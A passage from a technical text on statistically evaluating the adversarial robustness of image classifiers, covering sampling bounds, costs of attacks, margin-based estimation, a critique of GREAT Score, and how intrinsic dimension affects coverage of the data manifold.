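This result requires independent images that the classifier was not trained on. Ten frames from one video add little more information than one frame. Holding images out leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. Sicilia, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging*, applied Hoeffding's inequality to the ordinary accuracy of a skin-lesion classifier and had to withhold a tenth of about 9,000 labelled images from training. With 900 images, the one-sided error is 4.1 percentage points.

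Public test sets satisfy the second condition only approximately. Researchers have compared many designs on the same CIFAR-10 test images, so the winning design may suit those images slightly better than new ones. The bound also applies only to photographs from the distribution that produced the test set. *RobustBench* reports that robust accuracy on several related image collections correlates highly with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is encouraging, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't guarantee this correlation.

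Repeating an attack with different random seeds does not measure sampling error, which comes from the choice of test images. *RobustBench* ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models and found that the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points, but every run used the same images.

A lower bound on RA requires a verifier, and equals the certified share minus t. Subtracting t from the share that survives an attack doesn't give a lower bound, because the attack may have missed many weaknesses. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that even a very precise average gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. The average therefore can't replace the worst-point distance.

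### One sample covers every budget

If an evaluator measures robust accuracy at ten budgets and each bound has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50%. The simplest remedy is to allow each bound only a 0.5% chance of failing. For 1,000 images, that raises the one-sided error from 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points, and adding more budgets raises it further.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality avoids this penalty. Let F(ε) be the share of all images whose adversarial distance is at most ε, and let F̂(ε) be the same share in the sample. Then

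P[F̂(ε) − F(ε) > t for at least one budget ε] ≤ exp(−2mt²)

The right side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single budget. Since robust accuracy is 1 − F(ε), the true robustness curve lies, with 95% probability, entirely below the measured curve raised by 3.9 points. The bound therefore still holds if the evaluator looks at every budget before picking the most interesting one. It can cover all the budgets at once because they share the same images, so a sample that is too easy at one budget is usually too easy at nearby budgets.

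Pascal Massart proved the inequality with this constant in 1990, except for small values of √m × t that don't matter at 95% confidence. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removed the exception and showed that the error is smaller where F is close to 0 or 1. For example, over the budgets at which at most 5% of all images fail, the error for 1,000 images falls from 3.9 points to about 1.8.

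### Ranking close classifiers

Two classifiers should be compared on the same images. The difference between their scores then depends only on the discordant images, those where one classifier withstands the attack and the other doesn't.

Suppose 10% of images are discordant and classifier A is truly one point ahead of classifier B. Then A alone survives on 5.5% of images and B alone on 4.5%. The 95% margin of error for the difference is about

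1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ m)

This falls to one point when m is about 3,800. With that many images, the evaluator still has only a 50% chance of detecting a one-point gap, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below one point as above it. An 80% chance takes about 7,800 images. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for such paired results, uses only the discordant images.

Testing each classifier on a separate sample is much less efficient. If both have a robust accuracy of about 60%, reducing the margin of error on their difference to one point takes about 18,000 images for each. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* calculates that two independent samples of 200 examples each give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 14 points or more.

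Gaps at the top of a leaderboard are often too small to measure reliably with the number of images tested. On CIFAR-10, the leading model on RobustBench is 0.61 points ahead of second-placed MeanSparse. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of images, the margin of error with 10,000 images is 0.62 points. On ImageNet, the leader is 0.76 points ahead of MeanSparse, and the margin of error with 5,000 images is 0.88 points under the same assumption. A new set of images could therefore reverse either order.

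Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, measured how much a model ranking depends on which images are used. They ranked ImageNet models under AutoAttack using 10,000 random images, repeated this 100 times, and compared each ranking with the one from all 50,000 validation images. The average rank correlation was 0.907 (1 would mean identical rankings), with a spread of 0.0256.

Li and colleagues describe 10,000 images as RobustBench's default, but *RobustBench* says its ImageNet leaderboards use 5,000, chosen at random once and then fixed for every model. Fixing the images keeps the published order from changing between runs, but that order still depends on which 5,000 were chosen, and results vary more between samples of 5,000 than between samples of 10,000. Rankings also change more easily when models score closer together. Among the five ImageNet models that Li and colleagues test elsewhere,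 the closest two are 0.9 points apart, and random samples of 10,000 should rarely swap them. The trial therefore probably included models that were closer together.

Scores for single classes need more images too. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so the sampling error for one class is up to 4.3 points, or 5.5 points if that bound has to hold for all ten classes at once. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, which raises the error to 19 points. RobustBench uses 5,000 ImageNet images, about five per class, which is too few to rank the classes.

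### What the attacks cost

The cost of an evaluation is a product of four numbers:

cost = images × budgets × passes per attack × cost per pass

Each forward or backward pass counts as one query, as in the previous section. For example, attacking 10,000 images at one budget with 4,000 passes each takes 40 million passes. Running a fixed-budget attack separately at ten budgets would take 400 million. A minimum-norm attack obtains the whole curve of accuracy against budget in one run, so its total is not multiplied by the number of budgets.

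The last factor depends on the number of pixels. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so its computation grows in proportion to the pixel count. Running the same network on 400 × 400 images takes about 156 times as much computation as running it on 32 × 32 images. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and usually compares every patch with every other. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image has 196 patches and a 448 × 448 image has 784, which is four times as many patches and requires 16 times as many comparisons.

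Attack time can depend more on the network and its robustness than on the pixel count. *RobustBench* gives AutoAttack times on a single Tesla V100 graphics processor. A large CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours for 10,000 images, or 4.2 seconds per image. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet took 1.6 hours for 5,000 images, or 1.2 seconds per image, although ImageNet images have about 49 times as many pixel values. The ResNet-18 is much smaller, and its robust accuracy was only 25%, so AutoAttack could stop early on most images.

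On a consumer graphics processor, Li and colleagues measured about 60.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one large network, or seven days (169 hours) for 10,000 images. Their fastest network took 3.6 seconds per image, or 10 hours for 10,000. The table combines the time for the large network with the two-sided sampling error at 95% confidence.

| Images | Sampling error (percentage points) | Attack time |
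|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 1.7 hours |
| 500 | 6.1 | 8.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 17 hours |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 85 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 169 hours |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 845 hours |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many images, so extra images soon help less than a better attack. For one ImageNet model in the previous section, a stronger set of attacks lowered measured robust accuracy by 4.8 points, more than the sampling error with 1,000 images.

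Sometimes it makes sense to run a shorter attack on more images. To compare classes, *RobustBench* attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set with only 20 steps towards each of three wrong classes. The results differed from the full evaluation by less than half a point on average.

### Attacking 500 images and inferring the rest

A robust network's scores often indicate which images are close to a wrong label. The logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores, takes only one forward pass to compute. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a network margin-consistent if ranking images by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the nearest point where the network's label changes. For a correctly labelled image, that distance is the adversarial distance.

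The four correctly labelled images from the earlier examples have distances of 2/255 for the cat, 5/255 for the ship, 7/255 for the frog and 12/255 for the dog. If their logit margins are 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 3.1, the margins rank the images in the same order as the distances, so any threshold between 1.5 and 3.1 separates the dog, which is robust at 8/255, from the other three. If the ship's margin were 3.5 instead, no threshold would work. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a threshold separating robust from non-robust images exists for every budget if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

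They use this to estimate robust accuracy as follows:

1. Choose about 500 test images at random.
2. Run a minimum-norm attack on them to estimate their distances.
3. Find the logit-margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy of these 500 images at the chosen budget.
4. Run the network once on every other test image, and count those that it labels correctly with a logit margin above the threshold.

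Real networks are only approximately margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agree. This is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.75 means that about seven pairs in eight have the same order. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of 32 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for five ImageNet networks on 1,000 images.

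When the subset contained at least 300 images, the average gap between the estimated robust accuracy and the full AutoAttack result was usually within 2 points. This is a modest result, because attacking 300 random images and reporting the share that survive would give an average error of about 2.2 points for a network with 60% robust accuracy.

The gain depends on how often the threshold and the attack disagree, by the same arithmetic as for two classifiers. If they disagree on 10% of images, the margin of error with 500 attacked images is about 2.8 points, against 4.3 points without the threshold. Without the threshold, an evaluator would have to attack about 1,200 images to get the margin down to 2.8 points.

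The method failed for the other two networks, whose correlations were 0.28 and 0.43. At a threshold that caught 95% of the non-robust images, it wrongly flagged about 83% of the robust ones, compared with between 12% and 33% for the 30 other networks. The two networks where it failed were trained with methods meant to increase each image's distance from the boundary, although another network trained with one of these methods, for ℓ2 changes, had a correlation of 0.66.

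A large logit margin does not guarantee robustness, because the margin may shrink quickly as the image changes. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) makes this point using the Lipschitz constant, the rate that CLEVER estimates. An image with a margin of 6 that falls by 20 per unit of distance is closer to the boundary than one with a margin of 3 that falls by 5. Logit margins rank images correctly by distance to the boundary only when the rate of change is similar across images.

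For the two networks that failed, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict distances from the classifier's internal features. This raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. But the training used distance estimates for 5,000 images, so the method saves much less computation for someone who only wants a single robust accuracy figure.

The inferred figure is also no longer an upper bound. It can fall below the true value because it counts some images as non-robust although no attack has succeeded on them. If the attack on the first 500 images misses weaknesses, the threshold will be too low and the figure too high. An evaluator can keep a valid upper bound by using the logit margin only to decide which images to attack first, and counting unattacked images as robust if the classifier labels them correctly. This saves the time needed to attack the most robust images,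 which take the longest.

### GREAT Score

Li and colleagues avoid attacks altogether and replace the test set with images from a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into new pictures of a requested class. Their GREAT Score is meant to estimate the average ℓ2 adversarial distance over everything the generator can produce. For each generated image, the evaluator runs the classifier once, converts its outputs to values between 0 and 1, and computes

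score = √(π/2) × (output for the correct class − highest other output)

or zero if the classifier is wrong. If the two outputs are 0.90 and 0.05, the score is 1.253 × 0.85, or about 1.07. GREAT Score is the average over all the generated images.

GREAT Score took 0.038 seconds per image on the network where AutoAttack took 60.9 seconds, making it about 1,600 times faster. It also needs only the classifier's outputs, so Li and colleagues could apply it to six face-analysis systems whose networks they treated as hidden. On all six, scores were lower for faces with glasses. They checked this on one system with the black-box attack Square, and the system's accuracy under attack was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without.

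Li and colleagues used 500 generated images for each classifier. Their theorem on sample size is far too loose to support that number. For 500 images at 95% confidence, it bounds the error at 0.80, while the score can't exceed 1.25. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound of 0.076.

GREAT Score has mixed results in ranking classifiers. On 17 CIFAR-10 models, its rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66. An adjustment called calibration raised this to 0.90, but it requires attacking the generated images to find their approximate distances, so the method is no longer attack-free. Li and colleagues tried four ways of converting the classifier's outputs during calibration, which gave correlations of −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90, and adopted the one with the highest correlation. The 0.90 is therefore probably optimistic for a new set of models.

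For five ImageNet models, the correlation was 0.8. A random ranking would do this well or better about 7% of the time, since 8 of the 120 possible orders match a given order at least that well.

The generated images are another source of error, and testing more of them doesn't reduce it. Under AutoAttack, all 17 CIFAR-10 models were more accurate on generated images than on the real test set. The model that ranked first on real images scored 82.3% on them and 87.2% on generated ones. The two rankings also differed, with a correlation of 0.73. GREAT Score also assumes that every generated image shows the requested class.

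### Is GREAT Score a lower bound?

Li and colleagues describe GREAT Score as a certified lower bound on the average adversarial distance over the generated images. If that were true, the score and an attack would together bound that average from below and above.

A simple classifier shows that it is not true. Suppose the classifier's outputs are 0.999 for the correct class and 0.001 for the other class almost all the way to its boundary, where they switch abruptly. An image 0.01 from the boundary gets a score of 1.253 × 0.998, or 1.25, which is 125 times the true distance.

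Ordinary networks can be made to behave this way. *RobustBench* lists an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the average distance of its test images is at most 0.5. Multiplying all its logits by a very large number before the softmax doesn't change these distances, but it pushes the highest output to nearly 1 and the others to nearly 0. The average score on the same test images would then be about 0.948 × 1.253, or 1.19, more than twice the upper limit of 0.5 on the true average distance.

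The error comes from a step in the proof. Like CLEVER, the proof divides the classifier's margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can change. CLEVER estimates that rate separately for each image, whereas GREAT Score uses √(2/π), about 0.80, for every image and every classifier.

That constant comes from a theorem about smoothed functions. Smoothing replaces a function's value at each point with its average over Gaussian noise around that point. If the function's values lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the smoothed function can't change faster than 0.80 per unit of distance, even if the original function jumps. For example, a jump from 0 to 1 becomes an S-shaped curve with a maximum slope of about 0.40.

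In the proof, the noise is the generator's random input, so the theorem limits how fast the average margin changes as that input shifts. The next step applies the same limit to changes in the pixels of a finished image, but that doesn't follow. The guarantee covers a smoothed function of the generator's input, not the raw classifier that an attacker faces.

Li and colleagues support their claim with an experiment on 20 generated images, in which every score was below the distance that an attack found. The average scores of all 17 CIFAR-10 models were also below the attack's average distances. But these networks were trained for robustness, and their outputs probably change more gradually near the boundary than those of the classifier above. The experiment shows that the score can be lower than the true distance on such networks, but it doesn't show that this is always so. A high GREAT Score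 may help an evaluator decide which classifiers to attack first, but it doesn't certify any distance.

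## When the tested points must cover the data manifold

By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of images is enough to estimate robust accuracy, but not the worst-point distance. Bounding that distance from below requires test points close to every part of the data manifold.

The search for the weakest image has to stay on the manifold. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary, and some pixel arrays lie arbitrarily close to it, as *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) points out. The smallest distance to the boundary over the whole cube of pixel arrays is therefore always zero. On the manifold, it can be above zero if there are gaps between the classes. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models images this way, with a separate manifold for each class. In that model, the boundary of the most robust classifier runs midway through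 the gaps.

### How much one test point reveals about its neighbours

Let x and x′ be two images of the same true class y, a distance s apart. Let z be the valid image closest to x′ that the classifier labels as something other than y, so that ‖z − x′‖ = d(x′). Because x also belongs to class y, the label of z is wrong for x too. The direct route from x to z is no longer than the detour through x′, so

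d(x) ≤ ‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ = d(x′) + s

Swapping x and x′ gives d(x′) ≤ d(x) + s, so adversarial distance changes by at most s when the image moves by s. This holds for every classifier, however irregular its boundary, as long as both distances use the same norm.

The two images must share a class. If a classifier labels every image "cat", every cat image has an infinite adversarial distance and every dog image has a distance of zero, even if a cat image and a dog image look almost identical.

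Now suppose that every image on the cat manifold lies within r of some test point that also shows a cat. The weakest cat then has a test point within r, and the adversarial distance of that test point is at most r larger. After doing the same for every other class, the evaluator knows that

min d(xᵢ) − r ≤ d_worst ≤ min d(xᵢ)

If the smallest exact distance at the test points is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the worst-point distance is between 0.4 and 0.5. If r is 0.5 or more, the lower limit is zero or negative and gives no information. The test points must therefore be spaced more finely than the distances the evaluator hopes to guarantee.

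Attack results can't replace the exact distances in this argument. Suppose an attack reports a distance of at least 0.5 at every test point but has missed a change of size 0.2 at one of them. Subtracting r gives 0.4, although the worst-point distance is at most 0.2. With a certified lower bound c(xᵢ) at each test point and the attack's distance a(xᵢ), the correct statement is

min c(xᵢ) − r ≤ d_worst ≤ min a(xᵢ)

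Only the left side requires test points near every part of the manifold.

### Covering numbers

The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius r, centred on points in the set, that together contain it. It grows roughly as (1/r)ᵏ, where k is the set's intrinsic dimension. A line 1 metre long needs about 10 points spaced 10 centimetres apart, a square sheet of the same width needs about 100, and a cube needs about 1,000. If r is a tenth of the manifold's width, the same rule gives about 10¹⁰ points for k = 10 and 10²⁶ for k = 26.

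Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work out the details for a flat sheet with k dimensions and sides of length w, using ℓ2 distances. Place test points on a square grid with spacing Δ. The points of the sheet farthest from any test point are the centres of the grid cells, at a distance of √k × Δ/2. Setting this equal to r gives Δ = 2r/√k, so the grid needs about

(√k × w ÷ 2r)ᵏ

points. The ambient dimension n does not appear. A cleverer arrangement might need fewer points, but the volumes of its balls must still add up to at least the volume of the sheet, which sets a minimum. For a radius of w/10, the table compares the rule of thumb with both calculations.

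| Intrinsic dimension k | Rule of thumb | Minimum from volume | Square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 32 | 50 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| 26 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³⁶ |

The rule of thumb gives too low a count at k = 26, because a high-dimensional ball fills very little of the cube around it. In all three columns, halving r multiplies the count by 2ᵏ, which is 4 for k = 2 and about 67 million for k = 26. The number of test points is exponential in the intrinsic dimension, which is the exact form the "curse of dimensionality" takes here.

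The fastest AutoAttack time that Li and colleagues measured on one graphics processor was 3.6 seconds per image. At that speed, attacking 10¹⁰ images would take about 1,100 years. Setting r to a tenth of the manifold's width may also be much too coarse. If the manifold were 10 units wide in the ℓ2 norm and the evaluator needed r = 0.25, the rule of thumb would give 40ᵏ points, or about 10¹⁶ for k = 10.

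Collecting more photographs hardly closes the gaps. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) uses the standard result that the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour among N random images shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k). For k = 26, ten times as many images reduce that distance by about 8%. An evaluator also doesn't know the manifold's shape, so even if a set of photographs did cover it, that would be hard to recognise.

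### Does higher resolution raise the intrinsic dimension?

Raising the resolution does not always increase the number of test points needed to cover the manifold. For example, if each pixel of every 32 × 32 picture in a collection is copied into a 2 × 2 block, the ambient dimension rises from 3,072 to 12,288, but k stays the same because each large picture corresponds to exactly one small picture. The ℓ∞ distances between pictures don't change either, so the same number of test points covers the manifold at the same radius r. The ℓ2 distances double, so the number of points stays the same if r doubles too.

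A better camera may reveal details that copying pixels can't, such as a cat's whiskers or the lettering on a distant ship. Each new detail that can vary on its own adds a direction to the manifold. The manifold's dimension k can't fall as detail increases, because averaging blocks of pixels turns sharp photographs into coarse ones, and a smooth operation like this never creates new independent directions. This argument doesn't show how much k increases.

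Konz and Mazurowski came closest to measuring it. They resized the images in eleven collections, seven of medical scans and four of ordinary pictures, to widths of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 pixels. Their estimates of k barely changed.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture to 512 pixels adds no detail, so k should stay the same, as with copied pixels. Shrinking medical scans or ImageNet photographs does remove detail, and those results suggest that fine detail adds few directions the estimator can detect. But each estimate used at most 1,750 images, so few that even nearest neighbours differ in overall composition and small details contribute little to the distances.

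Pope and colleagues also shrank ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 and obtained estimates of 15 to 22, compared with 26 to 43 for the originals. But they used pairs of classes for the shrunken images and the whole collection for the originals. For CIFAR-10, whose images were 32 × 32 in both tests, moving from all ten classes to pairs lowered the estimates from 13–26 to 11–18. Some of the drop for ImageNet therefore probably comes from having fewer classes, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of resolution.

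### How reliable the estimates of k are

Most published estimates come from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Let T₁, T₂, …, T_J be the distances to the J nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate at that image is

k ≈ 1 ÷ (average of ln(T_J/Tᵢ) over i = 1, …, J − 1)

In many dimensions, a slightly larger radius includes many more neighbours, so the nearest few are almost equally far away. For distances of 10, 10.5 and 11, the natural logarithms of 11/10 and 11/10.5 are 0.095 and 0.047. Their average is 0.071, and its reciprocal gives an estimated dimension of 14.

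Pope and colleagues used this method to estimate dimensions of 9 to 19 for photographs of house numbers, 9 to 26 for faces and 22 to 37 for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. *Measures of Complexity for Large Scale Image Datasets* (2020) reports between 11.4 and 13.7 for three collections of street scenes and a less certain 30.1 for a fourth. Konz and Mazurowski found about 12 for photographs of skin lesions.

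Further tests on data with a known dimension show that such estimates can be far too low. Pope and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures of dogs with a network and chose how many entries of its random input were free to vary. The estimates for 64 and 128 free entries were nearly the same, between 20 and 32. When they added random noise with 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10, the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, tested two neighbour-based methods on an artificial surface with 128 dimensions and found average errors of 78 to 85.

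The estimated dimension also depends on the method. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got estimates of 7, 11, 21 and 96 from four methods. *3L-D* (2026), which estimates the dimension of video frames at falling light levels, relies only on changes between levels because the absolute values are untrustworthy. In the noise test, the estimates were far too low but rose steadily as the noise gained dimensions, which gives some support for relying on changes.

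Newer methods estimate dimension with diffusion models, networks that generate images by learning to remove noise. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports average estimates of about 130 for MNIST, at least ten times the neighbour-based estimate, and about 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. On artificial data with a known dimension, its method was often much more accurate than older ones. But on photographs, the estimates depended strongly on the diffusion model's design, and the usual procedure for choosing the noise level failed with the type of network that generates the best images.

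Using a single k for a whole collection is also a simplification. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found large differences in dimension between classes in three collections of small images. The class with the highest dimension accounts for most of the covering number. If the digit 1 has 66 dimensions and the digit 9 has 152, as *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* reports, then nearly all the test points must be images of the digit 9.

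### Dimension depends on the scale

Kamkari and colleagues use the surface of a thin ring doughnut to illustrate another difficulty. The surface has two dimensions, but from far away it looks like a circle, which has one. Their estimate of its dimension fell from two towards one as they increased the noise, which has the same effect as viewing the doughnut from farther away.

The method of Yeats and colleagues shows why noise acts as a measure of scale. They add random noise to an image and use a diffusion model to estimate that noise. The model can easily recognise noise that moves the image off the manifold, but it can't detect noise that moves the image along the manifold, because the result is another plausible image. Each undetectable direction adds about 1 to the squared error, so the total error is an estimate of k.

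If photographs are scattered around the manifold with a standard deviation of τ in every other direction, then an ideal model on a nearly flat manifold gives

estimate = k + (n − k) × τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Take invented values of k = 40 and τ = 0.002 for 224 × 224 images.

| Added noise σ | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 |
| 0.02 | 1,530 |
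| 0.002 | 75,284 |

Yeats and colleagues found a similar range of dimensions for 256 × 256 pictures of cats from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They worked in the generator's compressed representation, which has 16,384 numbers per image. As the noise increased, the estimated dimension fell from most of 16,384 to zero, the dimension of a single point.

The relevant value of k for testing is therefore the one at the scale of r. Details that together change an image by less than r need no extra test points, because one ball contains every version of the image. Whether the details are that small can depend on the norm. Suppose a camera randomly shifts every pixel value of a 224 × 224 picture up or down by 1/255. One ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains all the resulting pictures. In the ℓ2 norm, two such pictures are typically about 2.15 apart, so the number of balls of radius 0.5 needed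 to cover them all grows exponentially with n.

With ℓ2 distances and camera noise, the number of test points needed to cover the manifold can grow very quickly with resolution. The evaluator could avoid this growth by leaving the noise out of the manifold and counting it as part of the attacker's perturbation, but the noise would then use up part of the perturbation budget.

### Hitting a weak region by chance

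Between the average and the single weakest image, there is an easier target. Suppose the classifier is weak on some region of the manifold, and a random image falls in that region with probability p. The chance that m independent images all miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives

m = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Share of images in the weak region | Random images needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
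|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

The formula does not depend on n or k. If the attack succeeds on only half the images in the weak region, the evaluator needs twice as many test images. Conversely, if exact methods prove that 10,000 randomly chosen images are all robust, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.03% of all images are not robust.

This doesn't avoid the curse of dimensionality for the worst-point distance, because p depends on dimension. If images are spread evenly over the manifold, a region a tenth as wide as the manifold in every direction contains about one image in 100 when k = 2 and one in 10²⁶ when k = 26. For k = 26, random sampling needs about 3 × 10²⁶ images to hit the region.

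A directed search along the manifold can find such regions much sooner. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on artificial data, and these classifiers labelled more than 99% of random test points correctly. Unless the training set was very large, the search found a misclassified point close to almost every correctly labelled one, and these misclassified points could also occur in the data.

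They then rendered pictures of three-dimensional objects, so they knew exactly which camera positions and lighting could occur. Their search repeatedly tried small variations of these settings. For 71% of correctly labelled pictures, it found a camera position that caused an error, with an average change of only 1.83%. Changes in lighting caused errors for 42%.

Each such error occurs on an unaltered image, so the worst-point distance is zero. These networks correctly labelled only 58% to 82% of random pictures of the training objects, so random sampling would have found a mistake almost at once. The artificial data are therefore better evidence that search can reveal weaknesses that random sampling rarely finds.

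### Random changes around one image

People sometimes confuse the number of test images with the number of random changes needed to find an error near one image. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an image at a distance ε from a flat boundary and add a random change drawn from a ball of radius δ. The probability that the change crosses the boundary is at most

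½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a random change of up to ten times the adversarial distance finds an adversarial example is about one in 10 million. For a 224 × 224 image, it is below 10⁻³²⁸. The number of random tries needed therefore grows exponentially with the ambient dimension, even for one test image. A gradient attack on a flat boundary avoids this because the gradient points straight at the boundary.

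Sutton and colleagues also tested two ImageNet networks, on which a gradient attack succeeded for 94% and 97% of images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. Even at up to ten times the size of the successful attack, these caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, random changes caused errors on about 41% of vulnerable images, far more than the formula allows. The boundaries between those classes may be curved, or the attack may have overestimated the distance to them.

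Random changes are useful for estimating a different quantity, the share of noisy copies of an image that keep their label. This share is an average, and Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) note in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* that the error in estimating it falls as 1/√M for M copies, whatever the input dimension. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimate needed about 10,000 copies per image to converge. Even if every sampled copy keeps its label, an adversarial example may still exist.

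### Images needed to train a robust classifier

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves that training a robust classifier, as opposed to testing a finished one, can require exponentially many examples. In the paper's construction, each input has D values. The first D−1 values are each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule turns them into the correct label. The last value is tiny but also reveals the label. A classifier that reads only the last value is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can erase that value with a tiny change. A robust classifier must therefore learn the arbitrary rule, which takes examples of most of the 2^(D−1) combinations of the other values.

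For any number of training examples N, average robust accuracy stays below 51% if the number of dimensions D is set to log₂N + 7, rounded up. For 50,000 examples, 23 dimensions are enough. Prach and Lampert also prove that if some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᴰ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy against changes half that size, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. For δ = 0.1 and D = 10, that is 3.7 × 10¹¹ examples.

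Growth with dimension can be much slower on less contrived problems. In Madan and colleagues' artificial data, raising the dimension from 20 to 100 increased the training set needed for robustness about 100-fold, which is closer to cubic than exponential growth. At 500 dimensions, however, even 10 million examples were not enough.

Raising image resolution without adding detail has little effect on how many images ordinary training needs. Pope and colleagues resized generated pictures to widths between 16 and 256 pixels, and the number of training images needed for a given test error hardly changed. That number did increase when they raised the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 at a fixed image size. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) found that intrinsic dimension had a similar effect when training image generators.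 With 1,000 to 10,000 training images, results were consistently better for data with an intrinsic dimension of 10 than for data with one of 100.

### Balls needed to fill the tube around the manifold

A classifier is robust at budget ε everywhere on the manifold if it gives the right label throughout a tube, the set of all points within ε of the manifold. The manifold has k dimensions, but the tube has n, because an attacker can leave the manifold in any direction. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell asked how many balls of radius 1 it takes to fill the tube of radius 1 around a flat sheet with sides of length w. By comparing volumes, they proved that the number is at least

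π^(−k/2) × Γ(n/2 + 1) ÷ Γ((n − k)/2 + 1) × wᵏ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a fixed k, this expression grows in proportion to n^(k/2), so it is polynomial in the ambient dimension n and exponential in the intrinsic dimension k. The table uses w = 10 and compares the tube with the sheet.

| Intrinsic dimension k | Balls to cover the sheet, using a grid | Balls to fill the tube, n = 3,072 | Balls to fill the tube, n = 150,528 |
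|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | at least 49,000 | at least 2.4 million |
| 10 | 10¹² | at least 3 × 10²³ | at least 8 × 10³¹ |

For a two-dimensional sheet in the space of CIFAR-10-sized images, the 50 balls that cover the sheet fill at most 0.1% of the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that adversarial training, which corrects errors inside balls around the training images, leaves most of the tube unexamined.

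An evaluator can avoid this dependence on n by using balls slightly larger than the tube's radius. Suppose every point on the manifold is within r of a test point, and a verifier certifies a distance of ε + r at each test point. Any point in the tube is within ε of the manifold, so it is within ε + r of a test point of the right class, and the certified balls cover the whole tube. The number of test points then depends on the manifold's covering number at radius r. The tube count is so large because its balls have exactly the tube's radius, which leaves no room for gaps between test points.

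## What higher image resolution does to the size of a successful perturbation

Resolution could affect the adversarial distance d(x), the size of the smallest change an attacker needs to succeed on an image x. In trained networks, the change needed per pixel value usually shrinks as resolution increases, but the total ℓ2 size of the change often grows. Some theorems show that small successful changes are unavoidable in high dimensions, but they rely on assumptions that photographs appear to violate.

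### Concentration of measure

Suppose each of an image's n pixel values is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels the image "bright" if the average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary moves every value by about the same amount, so the distance to the boundary is about √n × |average − 0.5|. But the average varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.289/√n. The factors of √n cancel, so about 95% of images lie within 0.58 of the boundary at any resolution.

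An ℓ2 change of 0.58 moves each value by about 2.7/255 when spread evenly over a 32 × 32 picture, but by only about 0.2/255 over a 400 × 400 picture, which is less than an 8-bit image file can record.

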